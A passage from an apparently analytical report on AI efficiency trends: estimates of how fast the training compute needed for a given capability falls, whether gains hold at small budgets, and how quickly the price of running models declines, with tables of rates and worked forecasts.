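| 5 | 7 | 1.20 | 16× | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 1.85 | 70× | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | 1.04 | 11× | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.93 | 9× | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | 2.32 | 210× | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | 1.22 | 17× | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | 1.41 | 26× | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | 1.22 | 16× | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | 4.48 | 30,000× | 8 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.32 | 2× | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | 1.05 | 11× | 0 |
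| 60 | 2 | 0.75 | 6× | 0 |

The median slope is 1.21, or 16× a year. Scher also took a weighted mean, choosing the weights by judgement and giving zero weight to the thresholds with only two record-setting models. It is 1.76, or 57× a year, which Scher rounds to 60×. Averaging the slopes, which are logarithms, is right, since a plain average of the yearly factors would be about 2,500×, almost entirely because of the threshold at 45.

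Removing that threshold lowers even the weighted mean substantially, to 1.39, or 25× a year. The first model in the data to reach 45 was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with much less compute, according to the available estimates. As Scher acknowledges, algorithms did not improve that much in a week. The gap arose because the two companies had used different amounts of compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues describe a similar case, in which GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used a fifth of the compute. Treating that difference as algorithmic progress would imply a rate of 5¹², or 244 million times, a year.

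### Whether two expensive models drive the result

After Scher published the estimate, a critic argued that it depended mainly on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The critic said the developers of both models had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so any later model would look like a great advance.

Scher removed both models and repeated the analysis. The weighted mean fell from 57× to 44× a year, and the median stayed at 16×. At the thresholds of 30, 35 and 40, which neither model affects, the estimates ranged from 16× to 26× a year. The critic then withdrew the claim that the two models drove the result.

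Two of the critic's other objections are stronger. Results that range from 2× to 30,000× a year, depending on the threshold, suggest that the method can't give a precise rate. Catching up with an inefficient model is also easier than catching up with an efficient one, so a single average may describe neither case. Others will probably take longer to match a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google than a trend that starts with Grok 3 implies.

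Missing data adds to this problem, because the analysis needs an estimate of training compute for every model and many commercial models have none. OpenAI's o1 may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute. If so, including it would make the slope at that level less steep.

Scher and the critic disagreed more about method than about the future. Both in effect forecast how far the least training compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would fall within a year of that model's release. Scher forecast a factor of 20, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×, and the critic forecast a factor of about 13. The critic added that such a comparison probably overstates progress, partly because developers increasingly train with the benchmarks in mind.

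### Why the estimates differ

The largest difference is between catch-up and frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the training compute needed to reproduce an ability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the improvement in what the leading developers can achieve with a given amount of compute. Scher's method measures catch-up progress directly. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it involves comparing real models with ones that nobody trained, such as a model built with 2023 methods and 2025 compute. Researchers have to estimate such a model's performance with a scaling law.

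Catch-up is probably faster because a later developer knows that the ability is achievable, may have learned how the first developer achieved it, and can train on the first model's outputs. Anson Ho cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, which is reasonable only in a forecast about latecomers.

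The studies also cover different stages of training. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured only pre-training, and their data end in 2023, before reasoning models appeared. According to Anson Ho, early reasoning models brought a gain equivalent to about ten times more training compute on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Scher's figures include the higher scores from reasoning training but generally count only pre-training compute. Scher believes that post-training added less than 10% to the compute for most of the models. The long answers of reasoning models may distort the figures more, because part of the compute apparently saved in training is instead used each time the model is run.

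Training aimed at specific benchmarks can inflate any estimate that relies on test scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks on which major developers had published results with those on which they had not. Estimated ability was 0.12 units higher on the first group. This difference was not statistically significant and equals about a fifth of a year's progress at the frontier. At their average k, however, it corresponds to a factor of two in training compute, so even a small distortion in scores can matter when a forecaster converts them into compute.

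It is also unclear how much of the measured progress comes from algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a rate of 10× a year would make the methods behind the newer model about a million times more efficient. Anson Ho finds this hard to explain by differences in design and suspects that better training data accounts for most of it. If so, a group that knows the latest algorithms but lacks good data would miss much of the gain. Some gains may also appear only at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments that imply a halving time of about 7 months if compute grows as it did historically, but 13 months if it stays small and fixed.

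### The estimates from 2026

Later papers often cite the essay by Anson Ho, who was also first author of the 2024 scaling-law study and the Rosetta Stone paper. Ho reviewed the earlier estimates and guessed that the total training compute needed for a given ability, including post-training, falls by about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Ho made this estimate by judgement rather than with a statistical model, and says it might change from day to day.

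*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) gives a newer and much lower figure. It combines four estimates into a rate of 2.5× a year (0.92 in natural logarithms), with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. But half the weight goes to an estimate of how fast models become cheaper to run, which suits the paper's question about automated research. The other half is split equally among the 2024 scaling-law study, a study of image recognition and a set of experiments on individual methods. The average leaves out both Scher's estimate and the Rosetta Stone paper's, so it is not an update of Ho's 10× and shouldn't replace it in a forecast about training.

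Figures that look alike can also mean different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the 8-month halving time with a guess of about 4× a year by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of 3× a year. The 3× estimate comes from the prices of running open models, so the three figures agree less than they seem to. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a rate of 10× a year for "effective compute", which combines better algorithms with better hardware and higher spending, whereas Ho's 10× is for software alone.

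*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3× to 60× a year for algorithmic progress. This is a fair summary of the published figures. However, the low end describes pre-training up to 2023 and the high end describes catch-up on benchmarks from 2023 to 2025, so the range isn't a confidence interval for a single quantity.

### Which rate to use

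Suppose a frontier model needed 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a small organisation can afford 10²³ FLOP, about as much as the $200,000 training run of an 8-billion-parameter model in the first section's example. The compute needed must fall by a factor of 500 before the organisation can train an equally capable model. This takes ln(500) ÷ ln(yearly factor) years, where the yearly factor is how many times less compute is needed after each year.

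| Question | Rate to start from | Time for a 500-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| When will the same loss on ordinary text need this little compute? | 3× a year | 5.7 years |
| When could a developer get there without learning from a stronger model? | 6× a year | 3.5 years |
| When could a developer get there with the help of existing models? | 10× a year | 2.7 years |
| When will some model match the original's benchmark scores? | 20× a year | 2.1 years |

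The 10× in the third row is a better default for catch-up progress than 16× or 60×, because it allows for benchmark-specific training and for the inefficient models at the start of some of Scher's trends. The rate is uncertain, so the forecast should always include a range. With Ho's 80% interval of 2× to 50× a year, the 500-fold fall could take 1.6 to 9 years. Longer forecasts are also less reliable, because the data behind the faster rates cover less than three years, and several of Scher's trend lines cover less than one.

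None of these rates shows when a model will fit on a laptop. Scher compared Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model released seven and a half months later. The newer model scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, a rate of 40× a year. But it still had 30 billion total parameters, down from 72 billion, so the memory needed fell only by a factor of 2.4. The newer model also cost more to use, because the price per token was similar and it wrote many more tokens for each answer.

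## Checking whether the gains hold at small budgets

The rates in the previous section come mostly from models trained near the largest budgets at the time. A method that cuts the compute for a very large training run by a factor of 100 may save very little in a small one. Anyone forecasting what a small organisation could train therefore has to check whether the gains hold at its budget.

### The gain as a function of the budget

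People usually quote a method's compute-equivalent gain as a single number. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replace it with a function of the compute budget, f(C):

A model trained with the old method on C FLOP performs as well as one trained with the new method on C ÷ f(C) FLOP.

If f(C) is 2 at every budget, the method is scale-independent, and one small experiment is enough to measure the gain. If f(C) rises from 7 at 10¹⁶ FLOP to 1,000 at 10²⁴ FLOP, the method is scale-dependent, and a gain measured in a large run doesn't apply to a small one.

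Most published estimates assume that f(C) is constant. In the Rosetta Stone study, for example, Ho and colleagues assume that better methods raise b, which adds the same amount of ability at every budget. They acknowledge that better methods might instead raise k, the benefit of extra compute, in which case the gain would depend on the budget.

### Why separate gains don't multiply

Gundlach and colleagues first measured individual improvements with ablations, experiments that swap one part of a system for an older version. They used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

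| Improvement | What it changes | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-normalisation | Rescales numbers before each step instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of SGD | The rule for updating parameters | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding | How the model represents word order | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU | A calculation inside each layer | 1.17× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | How the size of updates changes during training | Under 1.05× |

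Switching from an LSTM, the leading design before the transformer appeared in 2017, to a modern transformer gave a combined gain of 7.9×, less than the 21.7× predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Four changes made since 2017 gave a measured gain of 1.33×, compared with a predicted 3.55×.

The likely reason is that the parts of a design work best together. An old part may work worse in a modern transformer than in its original design, so swapping parts one at a time exaggerates what each contributes. The researchers also found that papers proposing a method tend to report larger gains than later comparisons. A forecaster who multiplies the gains claimed in separate papers will therefore probably overestimate progress.

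The measurements themselves are rough. The 1.33× comes from curves fitted to many runs, and comparing individual runs gives 2.7×.

### Two changes that save more at larger budgets

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier token. To see how the gap between them changes with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each:

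> Loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is the estimated loss that no amount of compute can remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's loss falls faster as the budget grows. Setting the two curves equal gives a gain, f(C), proportional to C^0.28, so a budget 100 times larger makes the gain about 3.6 times larger.

| LSTM's budget, C (FLOP) | Transformer's budget for the same loss | f(C) |
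|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7 |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | 26 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 93 |
| 10²² | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ | 340 |
| 10²⁴ | 8.1 × 10²⁰ | 1,200 |
| 10²⁶ | 2.2 × 10²² | 4,400 |

Only the first row lies within the range of the LSTM experiments, and rounding in the published exponents could change the last row by a factor of two. A transformer without the four newer changes had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, so those changes seem to save a similar share of compute at any budget.

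The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide a compute budget between parameters and training tokens. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute for more parameters. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained Chinchilla, found that parameters and tokens should grow about equally. For 10²⁴ FLOP, the older rule gives 1.2 trillion parameters and 140 billion tokens, while the newer one gives 41 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens.

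By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching to the newer rule hardly reduces the compute needed at 10¹⁹ FLOP, so it makes little difference to someone training a tiny model. The reduction grows to 1.2× at 10²⁰, 3.4× at 10²² and 18× at 10²⁴. The newer rule also produces a smaller model, which may matter more for modest hardware than the reduction in compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it reduces the memory needed for the parameters by a factor of 29.

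Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the changes they studied together made training at the 2023 frontier 3,360 times as efficient as training an LSTM. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930×. The switch to transformers and the Chinchilla rule gave about 1,270×, or 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and the other changes multiplied that by 2.6. The 8-month halving time implies a gain of 22,000×, which is 6.5 times the 3,360× estimate. Better data and methods that the researchers didn't test could account for the difference.

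### Fast progress against one baseline, none against another

Suppose a developer adopts a modern mixture-of-experts transformer and never improves it, but trains it with 4.2 times as much compute each year, the historical trend at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that its gain over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year. Its gain over a dense transformer would stay at about 2×. If the gain over an LSTM starts at 1,000×, the figures are:

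| Year | Training compute | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000× | 2× |
| 1 | 4.2 | 1,630× | 2× |
| 2 | 18 | 2,660× | 2× |
| 3 | 74 | 4,330× | 2× |

Algorithms seem to improve exponentially when measured against the LSTM, but they don't improve at all when measured against the dense transformer. The second result better describes a developer who has invented nothing since year 0. Another developer who used the same method with a fixed budget would see no growth against either baseline. Before applying a published rate to a small organisation, a forecaster should find out which baseline it uses and whether budgets grew over the period.

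The constant 2× may be too simple. Forethought cites two studies of the gain from mixture of experts, one that found 7× at 10²² FLOP and another that found 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. Their estimates differ in size, but in both studies the gain grew with the compute budget.

### How far the experiments can support the conclusion

The transformers in the scaling experiments had only 1.6 to 29 million parameters. Anson Ho points out in the essay for Epoch AI that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and less than 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, while the conclusions extend to about 10²³ FLOP. How the gains depend on scale might change over such a range.

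Small errors in the exponents have large effects when extrapolated that far. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but very little time on LSTMs. One earlier study found that transformers improve faster with scale in speech recognition, but another found little difference between text models with and without LSTM parts.

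The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in every version of the calculation, so that finding is more reliable than the 3,360× figure. However, it covers only pre-training methods up to 2023.

### The record of small training runs

Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, accepts the main result and estimates that improvements to the core training method, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, have made training perhaps 10× more efficient since 2018, a gain of about 30% a year. This estimate allows up to 3× for mixture of experts, 1.5× for the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and 2× for those they left out.

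Byrnes attributes much of the remaining improvement to data, including text written by paid experts or generated by stronger models. He draws on Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), although Millidge also saw signs that new designs and optimisers were starting to contribute more.

One reader objected that DeepSeek's and Kimi's models use many methods that Gundlach and colleagues never tested. The reader also noted that DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher matched two 2023 model families on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute and no distillation. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data had about 20 times as much text from books. Gopher differed in both data and methods, so the comparison can't settle the dispute.

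Byrnes checked the estimate against nanochat, a small open-source language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. According to Karpathy, whom Willison (2026) quotes, OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. Karpathy's program beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests after three hours on eight newer chips, for about $73. The cost had fallen by a factor of 600 in seven years, or 2.5× a year. Byrnes suggests this split:

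| Cause | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Software that makes better use of the chips | 2.5× |
| Better data | 8× |
| Product | 600× |

Only the algorithms and data reduce the number of FLOP, together by a factor of 40, or 1.7× a year. The split is a plausibility check rather than a measurement. Gundlach estimates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that hardware alone improved about tenfold between 2019 and 2024. If so, the other three factors multiply to 60× instead of 100×.

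*Pretraining progress is mostly data* tests this more directly by combining seven training recipes and seven text collections from 2019 to 2025 and scoring the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text reduced the compute needed for a given score by 12.0×, and the newest recipe reduced it by 3.7×. Using both reduced it by about 15× in total, or 1.57× a year, much less than the 44× obtained by multiplying the two separate gains.

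The researchers suspect that better data matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from good text even when it is mixed with junk. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until training on all the text worked best. Better data may therefore be one improvement that helps more at small budgets than at large ones.

Gundlach's own evidence comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight data-centre chips. Entrants all use the same data and have achieved a gain of about 30×, almost all of it by using fewer FLOP. The contest started in 2024, but Gundlach treats its starting point as equivalent to GPT-2 and spreads the gain over the seven years from 2019, which gives 1.6× a year. Counting only the two years of the contest would give more than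 5× a year. The lower figure is probably a better guide to the long-run rate, because many entries applied methods published since 2019.

Some winning tricks work only at one model size, and the contest's founder expects several not to transfer to larger models. But in a test with 1.5 billion parameters, the gains were only slightly smaller than at 124 million. Gundlach estimates that including better data and better use of it would raise the total to about 300×, or 2.2× a year. Much of the increase seems to come from no longer training on the same text many times. Gundlach attributes only 2× to 4× to the quality of the text.

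| Evidence | Scale | Period | Data improvements | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, fixed budget | 10¹⁸ FLOP | 2012–2023 | Excluded | 1.6× |
| Speedrun | 124 million parameters | 2019–2026 | Excluded | 1.6× |
| Speedrun, adjusted for data | 124 million parameters | 2019–2026 | Included | 2.2× |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2019–2025 | Included | 1.6× |
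| Nanochat, with Byrnes's split | GPT-2's level | 2019–2026 | Included | 1.7× |

The estimates agree closely partly by luck, since only the first includes the switch to transformers and they differ in whether they count data. All of them are still well below the 3× to 10× a year that forecasters commonly use.

The first row also shows how much the halving time depends on the period chosen. The earlier version of the paper estimates a total gain of 155× at 10¹⁸ FLOP, most of it from the transformer. Gundlach spreads this gain over 2012 to 2023, which implies a halving time of 18 months. Forethought spreads it over 2017 to 2025 and gets 13 months. Because most of the gain came from one jump, including more years with little progress makes the halving time longer.

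### Will small training runs keep falling behind?

Past gains may have favoured large runs because researchers were looking for methods that worked in them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that if compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to develop methods for small budgets, as some academic groups already do. Gundlach acknowledges a related selection effect, since the study chose historically important improvements, which were likely to be ones that worked well at scale.

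Forethought argues that scale dependence makes future progress harder to predict. Scale dependence lowers the estimate of past progress at a fixed budget, which suggests slower progress if budgets stop growing. But larger budgets may also let researchers discover methods unlike any found so far, so past rates become a weaker guide.

Forethought concludes that a cap on the size of training runs would remain effective for longer than a fall of 3× a year implies, so governments would have less need to restrict research as well. It also concludes that if training runs keep growing, attempts to hold back better algorithms would probably fail. A method that saves 1,000× at large scale still saves a lot even when implemented badly, so researchers would be likely to notice it.

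Forethought also suspects that reinforcement learning for reasoning works poorly below a certain scale, because a model must solve some problems by itself before it can learn from rewards. The evidence is only suggestive. If Forethought is right, cheaper pre-training wouldn't remove this obstacle for a small organisation that trains a reasoning model from scratch.

### Small models made with the help of large ones

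Slow progress in training from scratch need not slow the spread of ability, because people with small budgets can build on the results of large training runs. They can download an open-weight model, train on text that a stronger model has written or filtered, or do both. For example, DeepSeek trained small models on R1's solutions. The small models' ability came from a large training run, but anyone with a copy of the solutions could have trained them cheaply.

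Small models can also keep improving as their teachers improve. In Byrnes's hypothetical example, one developer distils Claude Opus 3.5 into 100 billion parameters and another distils Opus 4.5 into 40 billion. The two small models might score the same, because the better teacher makes up for the smaller size. A reader objected that distillation is a one-off gain, since the gap between a large model and its small version may stay constant across generations. But even with a constant gap, the small model improves as fast as the large one, which is what matters for a forecast about laptops.

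Distillation also helps explain why estimates of catch-up progress are so much higher than 1.6× a year, since analysts usually leave out the teacher model's compute. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Anson Ho notes that some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find fast progress.

In the previous section's example, a small organisation needed a 500-fold fall in training compute, which would take 2.7 years at 10× a year and 13 years at 1.6×. The slower rate comes from budgets about 10,000 times smaller than this organisation's 10²³ FLOP, so the true rate for training from scratch may lie in between. But few organisations have to train from scratch while strong open-weight models are available, so 10× remains the better starting point for most forecasts. The slower rate would matter more if governments stopped larger training runs, or if developers stopped releasing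 weights and prevented others from training on their models' outputs. Even then, small developers could use open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

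## Measuring the fall in the price of running a model

Since 2024, the price of running a model that reaches a given test score has probably fallen by 5× to 10× a year. Published estimates range from under 2× to 900×, partly because some studies track the price of a token and others the cost of a finished task. All the estimates use sellers' prices, which are a poor guide to what it costs people to run a model themselves.

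### Building a price series

A forecaster can track the price of a fixed level of performance with the method Scher applied to training compute. The forecaster chooses a benchmark score, keeps each model that reached it at a lower price than any earlier model had, and fits a line to the logarithm of price against time.

Epoch AI applied this method to six benchmarks in March 2025. Its prices are averages per million tokens, weighted three parts input to one part output. The table shows the price series for GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, the test of graduate-level science.

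| Date | Cheapest model so far | Price | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | $4.68 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 | $1.49 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | $1.38 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 | $0.08 |

The line falls from $53.03 to $0.08 in 1.75 years, a factor of about 40 a year. Using only the first and last actual prices would give a factor of 27 instead. Most of the fall came in the six months to May 2024, and the price then barely moved for seven months, so a constant rate describes neither period well.

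Across benchmarks and scores, Epoch AI found that prices fell by factors of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. The slowest trend covers 18 months of prices for models performing at GPT-3.5 Turbo's level on HumanEval, a programming test.

The fastest trends are the least certain because they rest on few models and short periods. The 900× figure comes from four models released within seven months that matched GPT-4o's score of 53% on GPQA Diamond. The last of them, Microsoft's small model Phi 4, cut the price from $2.19 to $0.12. It scored exactly 53%, and Epoch AI puts the standard error of such scores at about 3 percentage points, so a slightly lower score, well within that error, would have excluded it. Without Phi 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash take its place in the series, and the rate drops to about 150×.

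The fastest trends also all start after January 2024. When Epoch AI excluded the earlier data, the median rate of decline rose from 50× to 200× a year. Prices may really have fallen faster in 2024, but Epoch AI notes that developers also seem to have used knowledge of the benchmarks in training more often from that year, which can inflate scores.

### Removing competition and chip prices

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running a whole benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price on offer at the time, which they took from archived web pages. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and include reasoning models, which Epoch AI had left out. They then fitted

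> ln(cost) = a + b × ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) − c × t

where t is time in years. At a fixed score, the cost falls by a factor of e^c each year. The main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

The cost fell by 5.3× a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7× on a practice version of AIME, and 4.7× on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from real software projects. The SWE-bench figure is very uncertain. It comes from 13 data points, and its 90% interval runs from 0.7×, which would mean the cost rose, to 32×.

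To estimate how much of the fall came from better technology, the researchers removed two other causes.

| Step | GPQA Diamond | AIME practice test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start with all models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| 2. Keep only open-weight models | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| 3. Multiply by 0.7 for cheaper chips | 3.2× | 3.3× |

Step 2 is meant to remove the effect of competition. Any company can serve an open-weight model, so sellers should already charge little more than their costs. Dividing the first row by the second suggests that shrinking profit margins made prices fall by an extra 1.2× a year on one test and 2.5× on the other. If sellers of open-weight models were also cutting their margins, the remaining 3× is too high. The split between margins and other causes is also imprecise, because the 90% intervals for the two AIME figures, 5.3× to 25.9× and 1.9× to 11.3×, overlap widely.

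Step 3 assumes that the cost of a given amount of chip performance falls by 30% a year. But Gundlach and colleagues cite a source whose title describes an improvement of about 30% in performance per dollar, which lowers costs by only 23%. Dividing by 1.3 instead gives about 3.6×. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a newer figure of 49% a year since 2023, which would make the result 3.1×. Neither correction changes the estimate of about 3× by much.

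The choice of models matters much more. When all open-weight models are included, not just the cost leaders, the fall in cost on GPQA Diamond shrinks from 4.6× to 1.2× a year. After the allowance for chips, the cost rises slightly. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers care more about speed or other abilities than low cost on these tests. The cost leaders are the right group for a forecast about the cheapest model available, but they do not show how fast a typical model improves.

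The 3× is also what remains after two deductions, so it includes every other cause: smaller models, better training data, distillation, better serving software and training aimed at the benchmarks.

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their overall rate is so far below Epoch AI's. They count the extra tokens that reasoning models write, they leave out the early years of the market, and they have almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Like Epoch AI, they found that prices fall fastest at high levels of performance. The cost of reaching the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31× a year, compared with 1.7× for the lowest. A very fast fall at a newly reached level will therefore probably slow.

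### Price tiers and price cuts in 2026

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorted 62 price records from 2020 to 2026 into three tiers and found much slower declines. Prices halved every 1.10 years in the cheapest tier and every 1.55 years in the middle one, equivalent to falling 1.9× and 1.6× a year. Flagship models, defined as those priced above $5 per million input tokens, showed no steady decline, and the fitted curve explained only 3% of the variation in their prices.

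Du did not hold performance fixed, so these rates do not contradict the faster ones. Someone who always buys a flagship model pays about the same price each year for a better model. Sorting models by price also understates the fall, because a model cut from $6 to $4 leaves the flagship tier instead of lowering its average. Du also applies the tiers inconsistently, because the example of the middle tier's decline starts with GPT-4 at $30, which is a flagship price.

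The study is more useful on competition. Du finds that the market changed in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o and the Chinese company DeepSeek entered at $0.14 per million input tokens. Du attributes the faster fall in prices afterwards to a price war. The fastest price declines Epoch AI found cover the same months, so some of that fall may have come from sellers accepting lower profits, although Epoch AI found no clear evidence of this.

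In summer 2026, prices again fell mostly for models below the flagships. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens. It cut the mid-priced Terra from $2.50 to $2 and left the flagship Sol at $5. Anthropic cancelled a planned increase for Claude Sonnet 5 from $2 to $3. Google halved the price of Gemini 3.6 Flash to $0.75, but only until the end of the year.

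Luna's fivefold price cut may reflect cheaper serving or a smaller profit margin, and the price alone isn't enough to tell which. Google's discount was temporary, but a series that keeps only record low prices would still include the $0.75 after the price returned to $1.50. A forecaster should therefore record the regular price and note the discount separately.

Some new models are also far cheaper than slightly older ones with similar scores. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Meta* listed these costs for completing one task in the company's Intelligence Index, with each model at its highest reasoning setting:

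| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember | 36 | $0.14 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37 | $2.39 |
| Muse Wonder | 44 | $6.95 |

Ember costs a seventeenth as much as Spark and scores one point less, while Wonder costs 50 times as much as Ember for eight more points. The comparison with Spark probably exaggerates the progress, because Artificial Analysis (2026) put a lower setting of Spark at only $0.55 per task in September. That setting scored 61 on an earlier version of the index, whereas even the highest setting now scores 37, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3*. Scores from before and after such a revision do not belong in the same price series.

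### Why the price of a token misleads

A user pays for a finished task, and the number of tokens that takes varies between models:

> Cost per task = tokens read × input price + tokens written × output price

Suppose a reasoning model replaces an older model that answered more briefly. Ignoring the short prompt, the costs might be:

| | Older model | Reasoning model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens written | $10 | $1 | 10× lower |
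| Tokens written per task | 10,000 | 50,000 | 5× higher |
| Cost per task | $0.10 | $0.05 | 2× lower |

The price per token has fallen tenfold, but the cost per attempt at a task has only halved, from 10 cents to 5 cents. Failed attempts also cost money, so the cost per solved task is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. If the older model solved 80% of tasks and the new one solves 40%, each solved task costs 12.5 cents with either model.

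Token use differs even between models with the same score. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared four models that scored about 51 on its index. Muse Spark 1.1 generated 94 million tokens to complete the index, and GLM-5.2 generated 141 million. Differences in token use affected Epoch AI's series less because it excluded reasoning models. In six trends that Epoch AI checked, the cost of running the test and the price per token fell at similar rates, and the largest gap was between 200× and 400× a year.

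The price per token can also understate progress when a newer model needs fewer tokens for the same task. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard math, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score in December, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). Its tokens cost about three times as much each, but the total cost still fell by a factor of about three in eight months, or 5× a year.

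For an agent that works for hours, the tokens it reads may cost more than those it writes, because the model receives the whole context again at each step. An agent that makes 50 tool calls, with an average context of 40,000 tokens and 500 tokens written each time, reads 2 million tokens and writes 25,000. That is a ratio of 80 to 1, compared with the 3 to 1 that Epoch AI uses in its average. At $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, the task costs $4.25. Many sellers charge about a tenth of the normal price for "cached" tokens, which the model has already processed. If that discount applied to everything the agent reads, the task would cost $0.65. A forecast about agents therefore needs the price of cached tokens, which most historical price records leave out.

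### Will the cost of running models limit progress?

Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that AI progress was coming to depend on spending more and more each time a model is used. When developers first turned ordinary models into reasoning models, most of the improvement came from letting them write much longer chains of thought, about 30 times longer in one example. A developer pays for training once, but longer output makes every use more expensive.

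Ord also argued that more reinforcement learning is a poor substitute for longer output. In charts that OpenAI published, 100 times more inference compute raised a model's AIME score from about 20% to 80%. Judging by the slope of the training curve, the same gain from reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times more compute. Such increases were practical while reinforcement learning used a tiny part of the total compute, but by late 2025 it was using nearly as much as pre-training. Ord concluded that longer output was the main way left to turn more compute into ability.

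Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied in February 2026, in the essay with the FrontierMath example. Denain accepted that the gains come largely with longer output but disputed that the added cost lasts, because the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by very roughly 5× to 10× a year. At 10× a year, a task that first costs $50,000 would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Developers can lower the cost by distilling the first model's reasoning into smaller models, training models to reason more briefly, and improving the chips and serving software.

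Denain objected that Ord had read the slopes for reinforcement learning from a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one published comparison, at a much smaller scale, a newer method gained more than twice as much from added compute as an older one.

Denain acknowledges weaknesses in the essay's case. Models below some size may never become good general agents, and distilled models seem more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest. Denain also calls Epoch AI's 2025 price series less than ideal evidence, because it omits reasoning models and is unusually vulnerable to distortion by models trained on the benchmarks.

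Data from Gundlach and colleagues support part of each argument. The cost of running the best model on a benchmark rose by 3× to 18× a year, while the cost of reaching a fixed score fell by 5× to 10× a year. With spending held constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast as they did without that constraint, as Ord's argument predicts. But on AIME and SWE-bench Verified, most of the improvement remained.

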